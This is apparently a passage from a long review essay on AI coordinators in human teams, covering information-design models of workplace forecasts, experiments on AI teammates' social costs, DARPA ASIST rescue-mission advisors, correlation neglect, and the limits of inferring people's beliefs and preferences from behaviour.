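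$$\mu_c=\frac{(1+\gamma)\beta}{h}=1.2$$

An exact forecast above 1.2 therefore helps the managers plan but stops them from reporting their preferences honestly. When the forecast is between about 1.10 and 1.30, the firm can get around this by having the AI disclose only that range. The managers then plan for the average, 1.2, and keep reporting honestly. Above the range, the AI publishes the exact forecast and the firm does without honest reports.

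That trade-off suits the firm better than the managers. Both benefit equally from better forecasts. But honest reports lead each manager to accommodate what the other wants, and the managers value this more than the firm does. Suppose they would have been honest if they had simply talked to each other without a forecast. The firm's best policy then leaves them worse off than talking directly whenever

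$$C_{\text{firm}}<G<C_{\text{workers}}$$

where $G$ is the benefit of better forecasts and each $C$ is the harm that party suffers from less honest reporting. This can happen only when matching the other manager's action is fairly unimportant ($\gamma$ below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41). At higher values, the firm does best to publish the exact forecast, and both sides gain the same amount.

Sinchaisri and Wang illustrate the policy with forecasts spread evenly between 1.01 and 1.35 and managers who are equally likely to favour a strong or a weak response. Their formulas give $G\approx0.0043$, $C_{\text{firm}}\approx0.0017$ and $C_{\text{workers}}\approx0.0089$. Compared with direct exchange, the firm's expected loss per worker falls by about 0.0026, while each manager's rises by about 0.0046.

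If both managers must agree to use the AI before they learn their own circumstances, the firm has to offer a policy that they don't expect to make them worse off. It can't pay them to accept in this model, so it changes what the AI tells them. Among policies with a single vague range centred on 1.2, the firm widens the range until the managers expect to be no worse off. In the example, the range grows to about 1.06 to 1.34, and the firm's gain falls slightly, from 0.0026 to 0.0022. The managers prefer these vaguer forecasts because they can be honest with each other more often.

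A right to refuse would therefore protect the managers with little loss to the firm, but it would only leave them as well off as they would have been without the AI. To share in the firm's gain, they would need more bargaining power or a say in the AI's objective.

The model has only two workers, who reason perfectly about each other and know the AI's policy, and nobody has tested its predictions on real managers. It is still a useful warning because its AI never lies or makes a mistake, and all the harm comes from the firm's choice of what to reveal. A human go-between with the same information could cause the same harm, so the result is a stronger case against letting the employer alone write the policy than against AI.

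Supporters of AI coordinators can add that silence also influences people. If the assistant knows that nobody has searched room 2 and doesn't say so, Ana keeps acting on a false belief. Their stronger reply is to restrict how the assistant influences people. It can say what it observed and when, so that Ana can judge for herself. "No one has opened the door of room 2 since 10:15" gives her more to check than "go to room 2". The assistant can also send the message to the whole team, which makes it harder to steer members separately.

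### An AI voice among colleagues

Ana and Ben could have discovered their mistake by talking to each other, but an AI that joins the conversation may make that less likely. Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

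About 80 undergraduates worked in 33 groups, 17 with three students and 16 with two students and an AI. The groups had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber stranded in a storm. Midway through, they learned that he had ignored weather warnings. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and played a team member called Clever Lamarr.

The researchers used software to measure how the messages related to one another. Responsivity is how much a person picks up on teammates' messages, and social impact is how much teammates pick up on theirs. Afterwards, the students answered questions about how valued, accepted and connected they felt, and the researchers combined the answers into a belonging score.

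| Average per student | Groups with an AI | Groups of students only |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two scores were about a third lower in the groups with an AI, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Students with an AI teammate also felt that influence was less equally shared, and that difference was statistically significant.

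The AI talked most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students'. The students' messages were about as informative as those in the other groups, but less connected to what teammates had written.

Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation ($r=-0.52$). With only 16 groups, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly $-0.03$ to $-0.81$. The researchers also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so they can't say whether its talking was the cause. They found no sign that the differences grew during the session and concluded that the harm was immediate, but a study this small could easily miss a gradual change.

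In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, Graffius (2026) accepts the findings for this setting but objects that the study's title is too general. The experiment used one small model with one fixed personality, in groups of strangers who had not agreed on roles. Only three men were in the groups with an AI. The experiment also had no strong measure of whether the groups made good decisions, so students might have felt less connected but decided just as well.

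The most serious limitation is that the groups with an AI had one student fewer, so the experiment shows what happens when an AI replaces a third person. An organisation adding a coordinator to an existing team would instead want to know how two students with an AI compare with the same two students alone. A coordinator built to say as little as possible, like TARS, is also very different from a chatty teammate.

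Evidence from other settings suggests that the concern extends beyond this chatbot. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with an AI member communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams. Werdmuller's *AI can weaken relationships between people* (2026) quotes a survey of more than 1,000 desk workers that linked turning to AI instead of a teammate with reports of less trust and weaker coordination. The survey can't show which came first, because people may turn to AI when they already distrust their colleagues.

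An experiment outside the workplace gives better evidence about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with others. Some said they asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. Similarly, Ana might ask an AI coordinator where Ben is instead of calling him on the radio, and miss the chance to hear that he never reached room 2.

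Better design may reduce this drawback. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions with another AI teammate, Alex Ivy, which they limited to about 30% of the turns. They compared a version that challenged quick agreement with one that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions. Teams with the inviting version rated their own collaboration lower at first but higher by the end. Students nevertheless found that version less helpful in every session, so an organisation that asked only whether people liked the AI might have chosen the other one.

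The study had no teams without an AI, so it can't show that either version removed the social cost. The limit on talking was also loose, since 30% of the turns is slightly more than an equal share in a team of about three students and an AI. A coordinator could go further by sending people to each other. "Ana, ask Ben about room 2" gives less information than a full correction, but it starts the conversation the two of them should have had.

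### Keeping people in charge

Researchers who design for human agency want people to keep control over how AI takes part in teams, which doesn't necessarily mean removing it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri et al., 2026) reports a field study of an AI agent that took the initiative in several teams at a large technology company. The agent disrupted unspoken rules about how people worked together and changed whom they trusted, and employees had to negotiate the limits of its role. Qadri and colleagues call for research and design that deliberately preserve human agency.

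People should at least be able to see what an assistant has inferred about their beliefs. Before acting on its estimate, the assistant could ask Ana, "I think you believe Ben has searched room 2. Is that right?" Ana should usually see the estimate before Ben does, since a wrong guess could embarrass her or affect how he treats her. In an emergency there may be no time to check, but the team could still review the estimates afterwards.

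She also needs a way to correct them. If Ana says she is avoiding the room because of the ceiling, the assistant should accept this as her reason, even if that explanation wasn't on its list. But it shouldn't automatically accept her word on whether anyone has searched the room. Treating these corrections differently lets Ana decide how the assistant describes her without overwriting what it has seen.

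The right to correct the assistant's inferences works best when the team shares a goal. Sinchaisri and Wang's managers would have a reason to use it to exaggerate what they wanted. An employer might ignore their corrections and infer their preferences from their behaviour instead, but the managers could learn to disguise that too. If the assistant's policy gives people a reason to mislead it, it is better to change the policy, which requires giving the people being watched some power over how the assistant is used.

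## Do teams perform better with an AI that models them?

Suppose Ana's team, which has an AI coordinator, rescues more people than other teams. How to interpret this depends on what help the other teams had. If they had no advisor, the coordinator helped, but perhaps only because it had more camera views than the players. If they had a human advisor, the coordinator did better than a person in the same job. To show that modelling beliefs made the difference, researchers would have to give the other teams an AI that had the same information and sent as many messages, but didn't model anyone's beliefs.

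The Socratic trial compared advice with no advice. ASIST, the DARPA programme, ran a larger experiment that also included human advisors.

### The ASIST rescue missions

DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program aimed to build AI that could infer what its human partners wanted and knew, predict what they would need, and offer help that suited the situation. In announcing the program, DARPA (2019) argued that people work well together because they infer what their teammates think and build shared mental models of their surroundings, team and strategy.

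Advisors worked with live teams in the programme's third study. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes the task, a Minecraft search of a collapsed building like the one that ToMCAT followed. Each of the 113 three-person teams had two 17-minute missions. Each role gave its player different information. The medic could tell what injuries victims had, the engineer knew which rooms might trap a teammate, and the transporter could detect victims from a doorway.

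Most victims were worth 10 points, and critically injured ones were worth 50. The team had to take each victim to the right kind of safe zone. The researchers could make a mission harder by bringing down more rubble or disabling the players' maps.

Some teams had an AI advisor supplied by one of six research groups, and others had a human advisor or none. The AI advisors could follow every player's actions and field of view but did not know in advance where the victims were (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*). They therefore had a smaller advantage over the players than Socratic did, since it could see the whole scene.

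### Human advisors and an AI advisor

Pynadath and colleagues, who built one of the six AI advisors at the University of Southern California (USC), report that across the whole experiment, teams with a human advisor surprisingly did not perform significantly better than teams with no advisor.

The experiment could only have detected a large benefit, so this result doesn't show that human advice was useless. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 111 of the teams, about 14 for each kind of advisor. Its figures imply an average mission score of about 560 points, with a standard deviation of about 155. With so few teams, an advisor would have had to add roughly 150 points, the value of three critically injured victims, for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

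The USC agent modelled its teams in an unusual way. It did not keep track of what each player believed about the building, and it had no model of the rescue task. Instead, programs from other research groups sent it measurements such as players' trust in each other, their anxiety and whether they answered requests. It used these to estimate five qualities of the team:

- how well members managed stress and frustration;
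- how well they coordinated their actions;
- how motivated and confident they were;
- how well they kept track of resources and conditions;
- how well they helped each other.

The agent treated these qualities as the hidden state in a POMDP and chose messages it expected to improve them. It could congratulate a player, point out that someone was ignoring requests, or remind the team how much time had passed. Its designers set the links between measurements, qualities and messages by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork". Even a clear success would therefore have been weak evidence that teams benefit when an AI tracks specific beliefs, such as Ana's belief that Ben has searched room 2.

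The 13 teams with this agent had the lowest mission scores and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. But they scored highest for collective effort, ahead of even the teams with a human advisor. The agent used that measure as an input, and its model was built on the assumption that praise would raise the measure. The agent may therefore have raised collective effort, as it was built to do, without helping the rescue.

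Pynadath and colleagues give several reasons to treat the low mission scores with caution. Their teams had generally done worse on tests of gaming skill before the missions. The agent sent fewer messages than any other advisor and chose them without knowing anything about the task. There were also few teams.

They also compared players' behaviour before and after each kind of message. The agent could send each kind only once per mission.

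| Message | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that a player is ignoring a teammate's requests | Ignored requests | Fell in 12 of 18 missions |
| Suggests helping a player who has at least five unanswered requests | How often a player had that many unanswered requests | Fell in 2 of 20 missions |
| Congratulates a player who has brought in a victim | How often players completed activities | Rose in every mission |

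The first result is encouraging but weak. If the message had no effect and ignored requests were equally likely to rise or fall, they would still fall in at least 12 of 18 missions about 12% of the time. The poor result for the second message may also be misleading, since unanswered requests can accumulate during a mission whatever an advisor does. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that this message was irrelevant to the teams' goals, because how often its trigger occurred barely correlated with the final score. Researchers would need to withhold a message at random from some of the teams that qualified for it to measure its effect.

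### Later analyses of the rescue teams

To look for an effect on how teams talked, Jalal-Kamali and colleagues sorted the missions into eight groups by the topics in the players' conversations. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635 points. Given the first tenth of a conversation, their program correctly predicted the mission's group 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the largest group. Such predictions might help a coordinator notice a struggling team early, but the groups explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

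Each AI advisor was associated with a significant change in how teams moved between these groups during a mission, while human advisors were not. After messages from the USC agent, teams moved to a better group 26 times and to a worse one 16 times. That is a net gain of 12.5% of its 80 messages, compared with 5.5% for human advisors and slightly negative figures for the other five AI advisors. But the USC agent's weaker teams had more room to improve, and a difference of ten moves could be chance. (Gurney and Pynadath, who helped build the agent, are also authors of this analysis.)

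The conversations also suggested that the teams without an advisor were unusually strong. Sixteen of their 28 missions were in the best three groups, compared with nine of 28 for the USC agent. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the difference came from who was on the teams, not the advice. Their data can't establish this, because the advisors were already present during the conversations. A team might talk like a weak one because its advisor kept distracting it. The skill tests, which players took before the missions, are better evidence that the USC agent had weaker teams.

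Williams and colleagues found that encouragement made up 30% of the AI advisors' messages, updates on the mission 6.5% and useful information about the situation 3%. In teams' second missions, scores tended to be higher when more of the messages were information ($r=0.32$) or updates ($r=0.25$), and lower when more were encouragement ($r=-0.24$). One advisor sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. Such repetition may explain why encouragement looked harmful here but the USC agent's single compliments did not. Advisors may also have sent more encouragement to teams that were doing badly.

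*Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separated out messages that referred to what a player seemed to think or need, such as one telling a player that he appeared to need help with a critical victim and should ask for it. These messages are closest to the advice ASIST was meant to produce. Among teams with one of the advisors, those that received a larger share of these messages placed more markers to share information ($r=0.60$). Among teams with another advisor, those that received a larger share removed more markers ($r=0.71$), which can keep the shared map up to date.

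Neither correlation shows that the teams rescued more people. The analysis was exploratory and tested many combinations of message and outcome, so some of the correlations are probably chance. It is also unclear whether the messages affected the teams' behavior or the behavior prompted the messages. Teams placed fewer markers when more of the USC agent's messages were about markers, perhaps because the agent was reminding teams that were neglecting to place them.

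### Bomb disposal and differences between teams

The programme's fourth study used a different task and two new AI advisors. Teams of three had ten minutes to dispose of bombs, which needed up to three coloured tools, used in the right order. No player could carry all three colours, so some bombs required teamwork. Teams could stop the clock by returning to a shop, where they could buy tools and plan for as long as they liked. The advisors gave advice about teamwork but could not tell players where to go. Players chose their answers from prepared replies.

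*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 of these missions and reports no clear performance benefit over what teams without an AI might be expected to achieve. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomly assigned control group, but the study was large enough to reveal differences between teams.

The researchers classified teams by their potential for the task, based on gaming experience and sense of direction. They also classified them by their potential for teamwork, based on a test of reading emotions in photographs of eyes and questionnaires about working with others. Teams with high potential of either kind rated their advisors as more trustworthy than teams with neither did. A team's score on the task made no significant difference to how it rated its advisor. The ratings may therefore depend more on the team than on the quality of the advice.

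Teams with both kinds of potential also seemed to benefit most from suggestions about sharing out the work. The researchers think that strong players may otherwise have concentrated on their own jobs. But *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, on the group's earlier work with the rescue missions, suggests that AI advisors could be most valuable to less experienced or weaker teams. The tasks and advisors were different, so both conclusions could be right. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning strong and weak teams to work with or without an advisor.

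There is clearer evidence that advice about the task itself helps. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), an AI told a person in charge of several drones which actions to take. Operators searched a significantly larger share of the area with its help. They completed the scenarios in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed. As in the Socratic trial, the advice could have helped simply by telling people what to do next.

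### Did the rescue task need theory of mind?

Gurney argued in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) that the ASIST tasks were a poor test of theory of mind because teams could do well without much social interaction. He argued that the AI advisors could still be useful, but that their ability to model minds was largely redundant. Gurney worked on the USC agent, so he knows the experiment well, but his argument also offers an excuse for the agent's results.

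He proposes a rule for when an AI should reason about another agent's mind:

$$\lambda_1\,IA+\lambda_2\,(1-AT)+\lambda_3\,|RS-1|>\theta$$

$IA$ measures how much the agents' information differs. $AT$ is how easily the AI can find a good action without modelling the other agent. $RS$ is the AI's estimate of its own sophistication divided by the other agent's. Gurney designed the rule for conflicts between two agents and has not yet tested it, and the weights $\lambda$ and the threshold $\theta$ have no agreed values. He considers a difference in information essential, because without one there is nothing to infer, but this version of the formula can exceed the threshold even when $IA$ is zero.

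The rule helps explain what may have gone wrong. Only the engineer knew where the dangerous rooms were, but the rescue players could talk to each other and share a map, so they could often remove this difference in information themselves. An advisor could also give useful advice, such as how much time was left, without knowing what anyone believed. The USC agent's low scores are therefore poor evidence about whether modelling minds helps, and so would be any success by another advisor.

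Gurney argues that a fair test needs a task that requires theory of mind because the situation is complex and the players have different information. The message that would help Ana depends on why she is avoiding room 2. If the players had little chance to talk, an advisor working only from the fact that the room was unsearched would often send the wrong message.

The experiment would also need four groups: teams with an AI that modelled beliefs, teams with the same AI without the belief model, teams with a human advisor who had the same information, and teams with no advisor. The researchers should measure players' skill first and spread strong and weak teams evenly across the groups. They could pause the game to ask players what they believed, because Gurney recommends measuring the accuracy of an AI's inferences separately from what people do.

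Such an experiment would need about 150 teams per group to detect a benefit of 50 points, the score for rescuing one critically injured victim, if scores varied as much as they did in the rescue missions. The online system for the bomb-disposal study ran many missions at once without an administrator, which shows that an experiment of this size is feasible, though many of the study's players took part repeatedly.

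Two smaller experiments compared an AI with and without a model of its partner, but neither was a fair test. In the burger game, the model made no significant difference to scores, but almost nothing was hidden from the players. The building task with private pictures had only five participants. In both experiments, the AI worked with one person as a teammate, not as a coordinator.

### The speed of an AI teammate

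An AI's timing can change how a team works even if its model of its partner stays the same. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in 2026 with two studies in *Overcooked*, reported in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*. The AI had learned the game by playing with copies of itself. In one study it acted at its natural speed, once per frame. In the other, the researchers slowed the same AI to the pace of human players. They analysed data from 91 people who played with the fast version, 85 who played with the slow one, and 62 pairs of people.

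The researchers measured success with the ratio

$$\hat p=\frac{X_{\text{mixed}}}{\max(X_{\text{human}},\,X_{\text{AI}})}$$

where each $X$ is the average number of soups delivered by mixed, all-human or all-AI teams. A value above one would mean that mixed teams did better than both of the others. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slow one.

Slowing the AI also made the all-AI teams much worse, which could raise the ratio sharply even if mixed teams did no better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all-human teams delivered 8 soups and mixed teams delivered 6 with either version of the AI. If all-AI teams delivered 46 at full speed and 8 when slowed, the ratio would still rise from $6/46=0.13$ to $6/8=0.75$. Roessling and colleagues accept that matching speeds did not improve overall team performance, and mixed teams with the slow AI still delivered fewer soups than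 pairs of people.

The division of work did change with the AI's speed. People did more of every job than the fast AI, but the slow AI concentrated more on putting onions in the pot while people did more of the plating and delivery. An observer might have thought the slow AI understood its partner's role better, though both versions ran the same program. A test of theory of mind therefore has to give an AI the same timing with and without it, especially since reasoning about a partner may itself slow the AI down.

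### When an AI repeats what someone already knows

Accurate advice can also mislead someone who doesn't realise it comes from evidence she already has. Suppose Ana hears a knock from room 2, which counts 3 points towards someone being inside. She also sees two signs that the room is empty, worth 2 points each, so the evidence favours an empty room by 4 to 3. An AI that heard the same knock then tells her someone is inside. If she treats this as new evidence, she counts the knock twice and reaches the opposite conclusion, by 6 to 4.

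Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap completely decides according to

$$\hat\ell=\ell_H+\hat\beta\,\ell_A$$

where $\ell_H$ is the strength of her own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the strength of the AI's, and $\hat\beta$ is how much she trusts it. The sign of the total determines her answer. In the example, Ana's own evidence is $3-4=-1$ and the AI's is $+3$, so full trust gives $+2$ and she decides that someone is inside. If she gave the AI's message only a quarter of its proper weight, the total would be $-0.25$ and she would correctly follow the evidence. Some distrust can therefore compensate for double counting.

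A better AI can make a person less accurate if she doesn't recognise that its evidence overlaps with hers. For weak AIs, this happens when she already has more than a share $1-\hat\beta/2$ of the AI's evidence, or more than half if she trusts it fully. Suppose she would be right 84.1% of the time alone and already has all of the AI's evidence. By Kong and colleagues' formula, an AI that is right 62% of the time reduces her accuracy to 83.3%, and one that is right 72% of the time reduces it to 82.7%. These losses are small, but she would lose nothing if she recognised the overlap.

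Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that 643 people answered with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both now old. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. If they had judged better how much to trust the AI, accuracy would have risen by about another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost not at all with Llama.

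MIT's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), emphasises people who don't notice when an AI repeats what they already know. The ChatBench data are weak evidence for that part of the theory. People and the AI shared relatively little evidence, so the researchers could not estimate precisely how well people noticed the overlap.

The theory suggests a use for an AI that models its teammates. If an AI coordinator knew that Ana had heard the knock, it could say that its warning was based on the same sound, or tell her only what she had missed. Nobody has tested whether this would help a team.

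### How well people understand the AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* uses ChatBench to examine how well people model an AI, rather than how well an AI models people. 667 people answered questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o improved their accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama was right only 39% of the time on its own.

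The researchers separately estimated each person's ability to work alone and with an AI. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with an AI. The researchers also had language models rate people's prompts for signs that they were considering what information the AI had and adapting to it. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but not clearly better alone. When a person's prompts showed more of these signs than usual for that person, the AI's answers tended to be better.

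This is weaker evidence than an experiment that trained some people to think about what an AI knows. A clear, detailed prompt might get a high rating and a good answer even if the person who wrote it had not thought about the AI. The researchers controlled for prompt length and readability, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

The two analyses of ChatBench also differ on whether GPT-4o does better alone or with a person. Kong and colleagues' model implies that GPT-4o would do better alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people using GPT-4o did better than the 71% it achieved alone. The analyses used slightly different samples and very different methods, so the dataset does not settle whether people improved on GPT-4o's performance alone.

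*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also compares two datasets. In ChatBench, people could discuss a question with the AI, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. In the other, 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The datasets had different tasks and AIs, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. Most ASIST advisors' messages were closer to fixed advice than to conversation, so letting players question an advisor might help them as much as improving its model of their beliefs.

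### Which comparison each result supports

| Evidence | What it compared | Did it isolate the effect of modelling minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic trial | AI advisor and no advisor | No, because the advisor also saw more than the players |
| Drone study | AI advisor and no advisor | No |
| ASIST rescue missions | AI advisors, human advisors and no advisor | No, because the advisors differed in many ways |
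| Burger game | The same AI teammate with and without theory of mind | Yes, but there was little hidden information |
| Roessling and colleagues | The same AI teammate at two speeds, and pairs of people | No, because they changed only its speed |
| Kong and colleagues | A person with an AI and a person alone | No |
| *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* | A person with an AI and the same person alone | No, because it measured people's models of the AI |

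An organisation deciding whether to use an AI coordinator mainly needs to know whether teams do better with it than with no advisor. The Socratic trial shows that they can in a simple game. Staff may care whether the benefit comes from modelling beliefs or from an extra camera, even if the organisation doesn't.

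## Where inferences about people and AI agents fail

An assistant can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still misread a teammate. The teammate's behaviour may fit several explanations, or the assistant may not have considered the right one. The assistant may also misjudge how people act on their beliefs, or run out of time to work out what each team member thinks the others think. More observation solves only some of these problems and can make others worse.

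### Behaviour that fits several explanations

Ana walks past room 2 without searching it. She may want to find every victim but believe the room is empty, or she may believe someone is inside but care more about staying out of danger. If the assistant assumes the first explanation when the second is true, it will tell her that the room still needs searching, which she already knows.

Watching her in other situations often helps. If she runs into a dangerous room as soon as she hears a voice, danger alone probably isn't what keeps her out of room 2. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of watching is enough to work out what she wants if the observer doesn't know how rational she is. They separate what a person wants, her reward function $R$, from her planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour.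 The planner includes her biases and limitations, such as forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. The result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Two descriptions of Ana show the problem:

- She wants victims found, and always picks the action that serves this aim best.
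- She wants victims missed, and always picks the action that serves this aim worst.

Whether we describe her as maximising $R$ or minimising $-R$, we predict that she will search every room. If $R$ gives 1 for searching and 0 for walking on, then $-R$ gives $-1$ for searching and 0 for walking on, so she will search under either description.

The second description is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. By that measure the two descriptions are about equally simple, because the second only adds two minus signs. They argue that some useless explanations are simpler than any realistic one, for example that Ana wants nothing and just behaves this way. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because a program's length depends on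 the programming language.

The observer therefore needs assumptions that cannot come from observation. Team assistants already make such assumptions. TARS assumes that team members share a task, and EPike assumes that people do only what they think is feasible. By watching a team, an observer can find that its assumptions predict badly, but it cannot choose between two sets that predict equally well.

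The assistant can ask Ana for her reasons, but under the theorem her answer counts as more behaviour. It reveals her reasons only if the assistant can assume she is honest, and workers with private interests may not be.

### Explanations missing from the list

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) worked out what an agent can and cannot learn from a fixed list of explanations for another player's behaviour. Each explanation, called a type, is a complete program for how the player might behave. The agent compares each type's predictions with what the player does, updates the types' probabilities and picks the action with the best expected result.

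If the player's true type never changes and is on the list with a starting probability above zero, the agent's predictions will eventually reach any desired level of accuracy. But the agent may never learn which type is the true one. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, a patient person stops listening to an assistant after a bad message with probability 0.1, and an impatient person with probability 0.5. A person who stops never listens again. Ana stops after the first bad message. If both types were equally likely at first, the probability that she is impatient is now 0.83. The assistant can predict perfectly that she will ignore it from then on, but that probability will never change, because both types behave identically once they have stopped listening.

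People who change their behavior cause a different problem. If the only types the agent considers are "always goes left" and "always goes right", it rules out both once the player has gone each way. Albrecht and colleagues show that the agent can avoid this by adding the likelihoods of a player's actions under each type, instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule requires. But adding makes the agent slower to reject wrong types, and sometimes it never rejects them. For example, if a player always goes left and the types are "always left" and "left half the time", the agent settles on probabilities of two thirds and one third however long it watches, whereas multiplying would bring it ever closer to certainty that the player is "always left".

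When the true type is missing from the assistant's list, more evidence can make the assistant confident in a wrong one. Suppose Ana passes five rooms because their ceilings are cracked, but the assistant considers only two explanations: she is leaving the rooms to Ben, or she is avoiding rubble. She would pass each room with probability 0.4 under the first explanation and 0.2 under the second. After five rooms, the first explanation is 32 times as likely as the second, and its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.97. Yet she had only a 1% chance of passing all five rooms under that explanation. Under the missing explanation, if she passes nine in ten rooms with cracked ceilings, the chance would have been 59%. Albrecht and colleagues warn that such probabilities compare the types on the list with each other and are "no measure of truth".

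A wrong list of types doesn't always do harm. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to choose the same side as a player who alternates between left and right. The types on its list, "always right" and "left, right, right", are both wrong, but both correctly predict that the player will go right on the second move, so the agent succeeds by then. If its list instead contains only "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the wrong side every time and never finishes, although it always expects the next move to work.

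Albrecht and colleagues give a mathematical condition under which an agent with a wrong list of types does as well as one that knows the player's true types. Existing software can check this condition, but only if it is given the true types, which nobody has for Ana. The researchers also developed a test that the agent can run during the task. The agent simulates behaviour from its favoured type, compares it with what the player did, and rejects the type if the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. In the example with five rooms, a simple test at the usual 5% level would reject the leading explanation despite its probability of 0.97. The assistant could then ask a language model for more explanations or fall back on a cautious plan.

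A mistaken inference can have lasting effects even if it is soon corrected. In 78 simple two-player games, Albrecht and colleagues gave their agent ten possible types for the other player, always including the true one. The agent usually identified the true type within 20 rounds, but the probabilities it initially assigned to the types could still affect its long-term results because its first moves had already influenced the other player. Similarly, if a coordinator initially treats Ana as careless, she may stop listening to it before it corrects its mistake.

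### Teammates who are not ideal planners

An assistant that knows everything its teammates believe will still mispredict what they do if it misjudges how people act on their beliefs. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) had 190 people steer a player across a grid to an assigned goal while an AI steered another. A model that assumed people would take the shortest route predicted only 45% of their moves, while a model trained on other participants' moves predicted 79%. Some of the first model's errors may not matter, since a grid often has several equally short routes. When people moved alone on a smaller grid, the figures were 71% and 84%, so having a partner may explain part of the difference.

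Many systems allow for mistakes by assuming that people usually choose well and go wrong at random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make systematic mistakes, and that these mislead such systems. For example, if Ben likes to walk on the side of the corridor nearer room 2, Bayesian Delegation would count every step as new evidence that he is heading to that room.

An assistant can also mistake caution for a false belief. Suppose a long corridor always takes seven minutes. A short one takes four minutes nine times in ten, but 24 minutes if debris has fallen. The short one averages six minutes, so if the assistant expects Ana to minimise her average time, it will predict that she takes it. When she takes the long one, the assistant infers that she thinks the short one is blocked and tells her it is probably clear. But she already knew that and didn't want to risk a 24-minute trip.

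In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) present an agent that adapts to how its partner weighs risks. It uses cumulative prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics in which people care more about losses than about equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. In simulations with partners whose attitude to risk it didn't know, the agent coordinated better than one that assumed its partners were rational, and it complied better with their preferences about risk. No people took part, so the results don't show how well prospect theory would describe a rescue worker's decisions.

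People misread other agents too. Yu and colleagues showed 200 people an agent's moves on a grid and asked which of two goals it was trying to reach. The participants were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A robot that assumes a human teammate can tell its goal from its movements will therefore often be wrong about what that teammate believes.

One solution is for the AI to make its intentions more obvious. Yu and colleagues trained an AI to choose moves from which a model of human observers would infer its goal correctly, and people then found its goal significantly easier to identify. In a further experiment, 400 people each played with one of five AIs, and both players had to reach matching goals without communicating. The AI that took account of what people would infer about its goal did best. In one layout, it moved upwards to show that it was heading for a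 star, and 10 of 12 people went there too. With an AI that had practised only with itself, 5 of 13 people chose the same goal as the AI.

This game gives stronger evidence than the burger game that an AI can improve a team's results by modelling its partner's beliefs. Players didn't know each other's goals, and one of the other AIs modelled people's behaviour but not their beliefs. Still, the experiment paired one person with one AI in a simple game, and the researchers' simulations show that the benefit depends on the partner.

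| Simulated partner | Average score with an AI that models behaviour | Average score with an AI that also models beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's goal | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Tries to infer the AI's goal | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Signalling a goal to someone who isn't paying attention can waste moves. An assistant may therefore need to check whether Ana is watching the robot before relying on her to understand what the robot is doing.

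### The cost of nested beliefs

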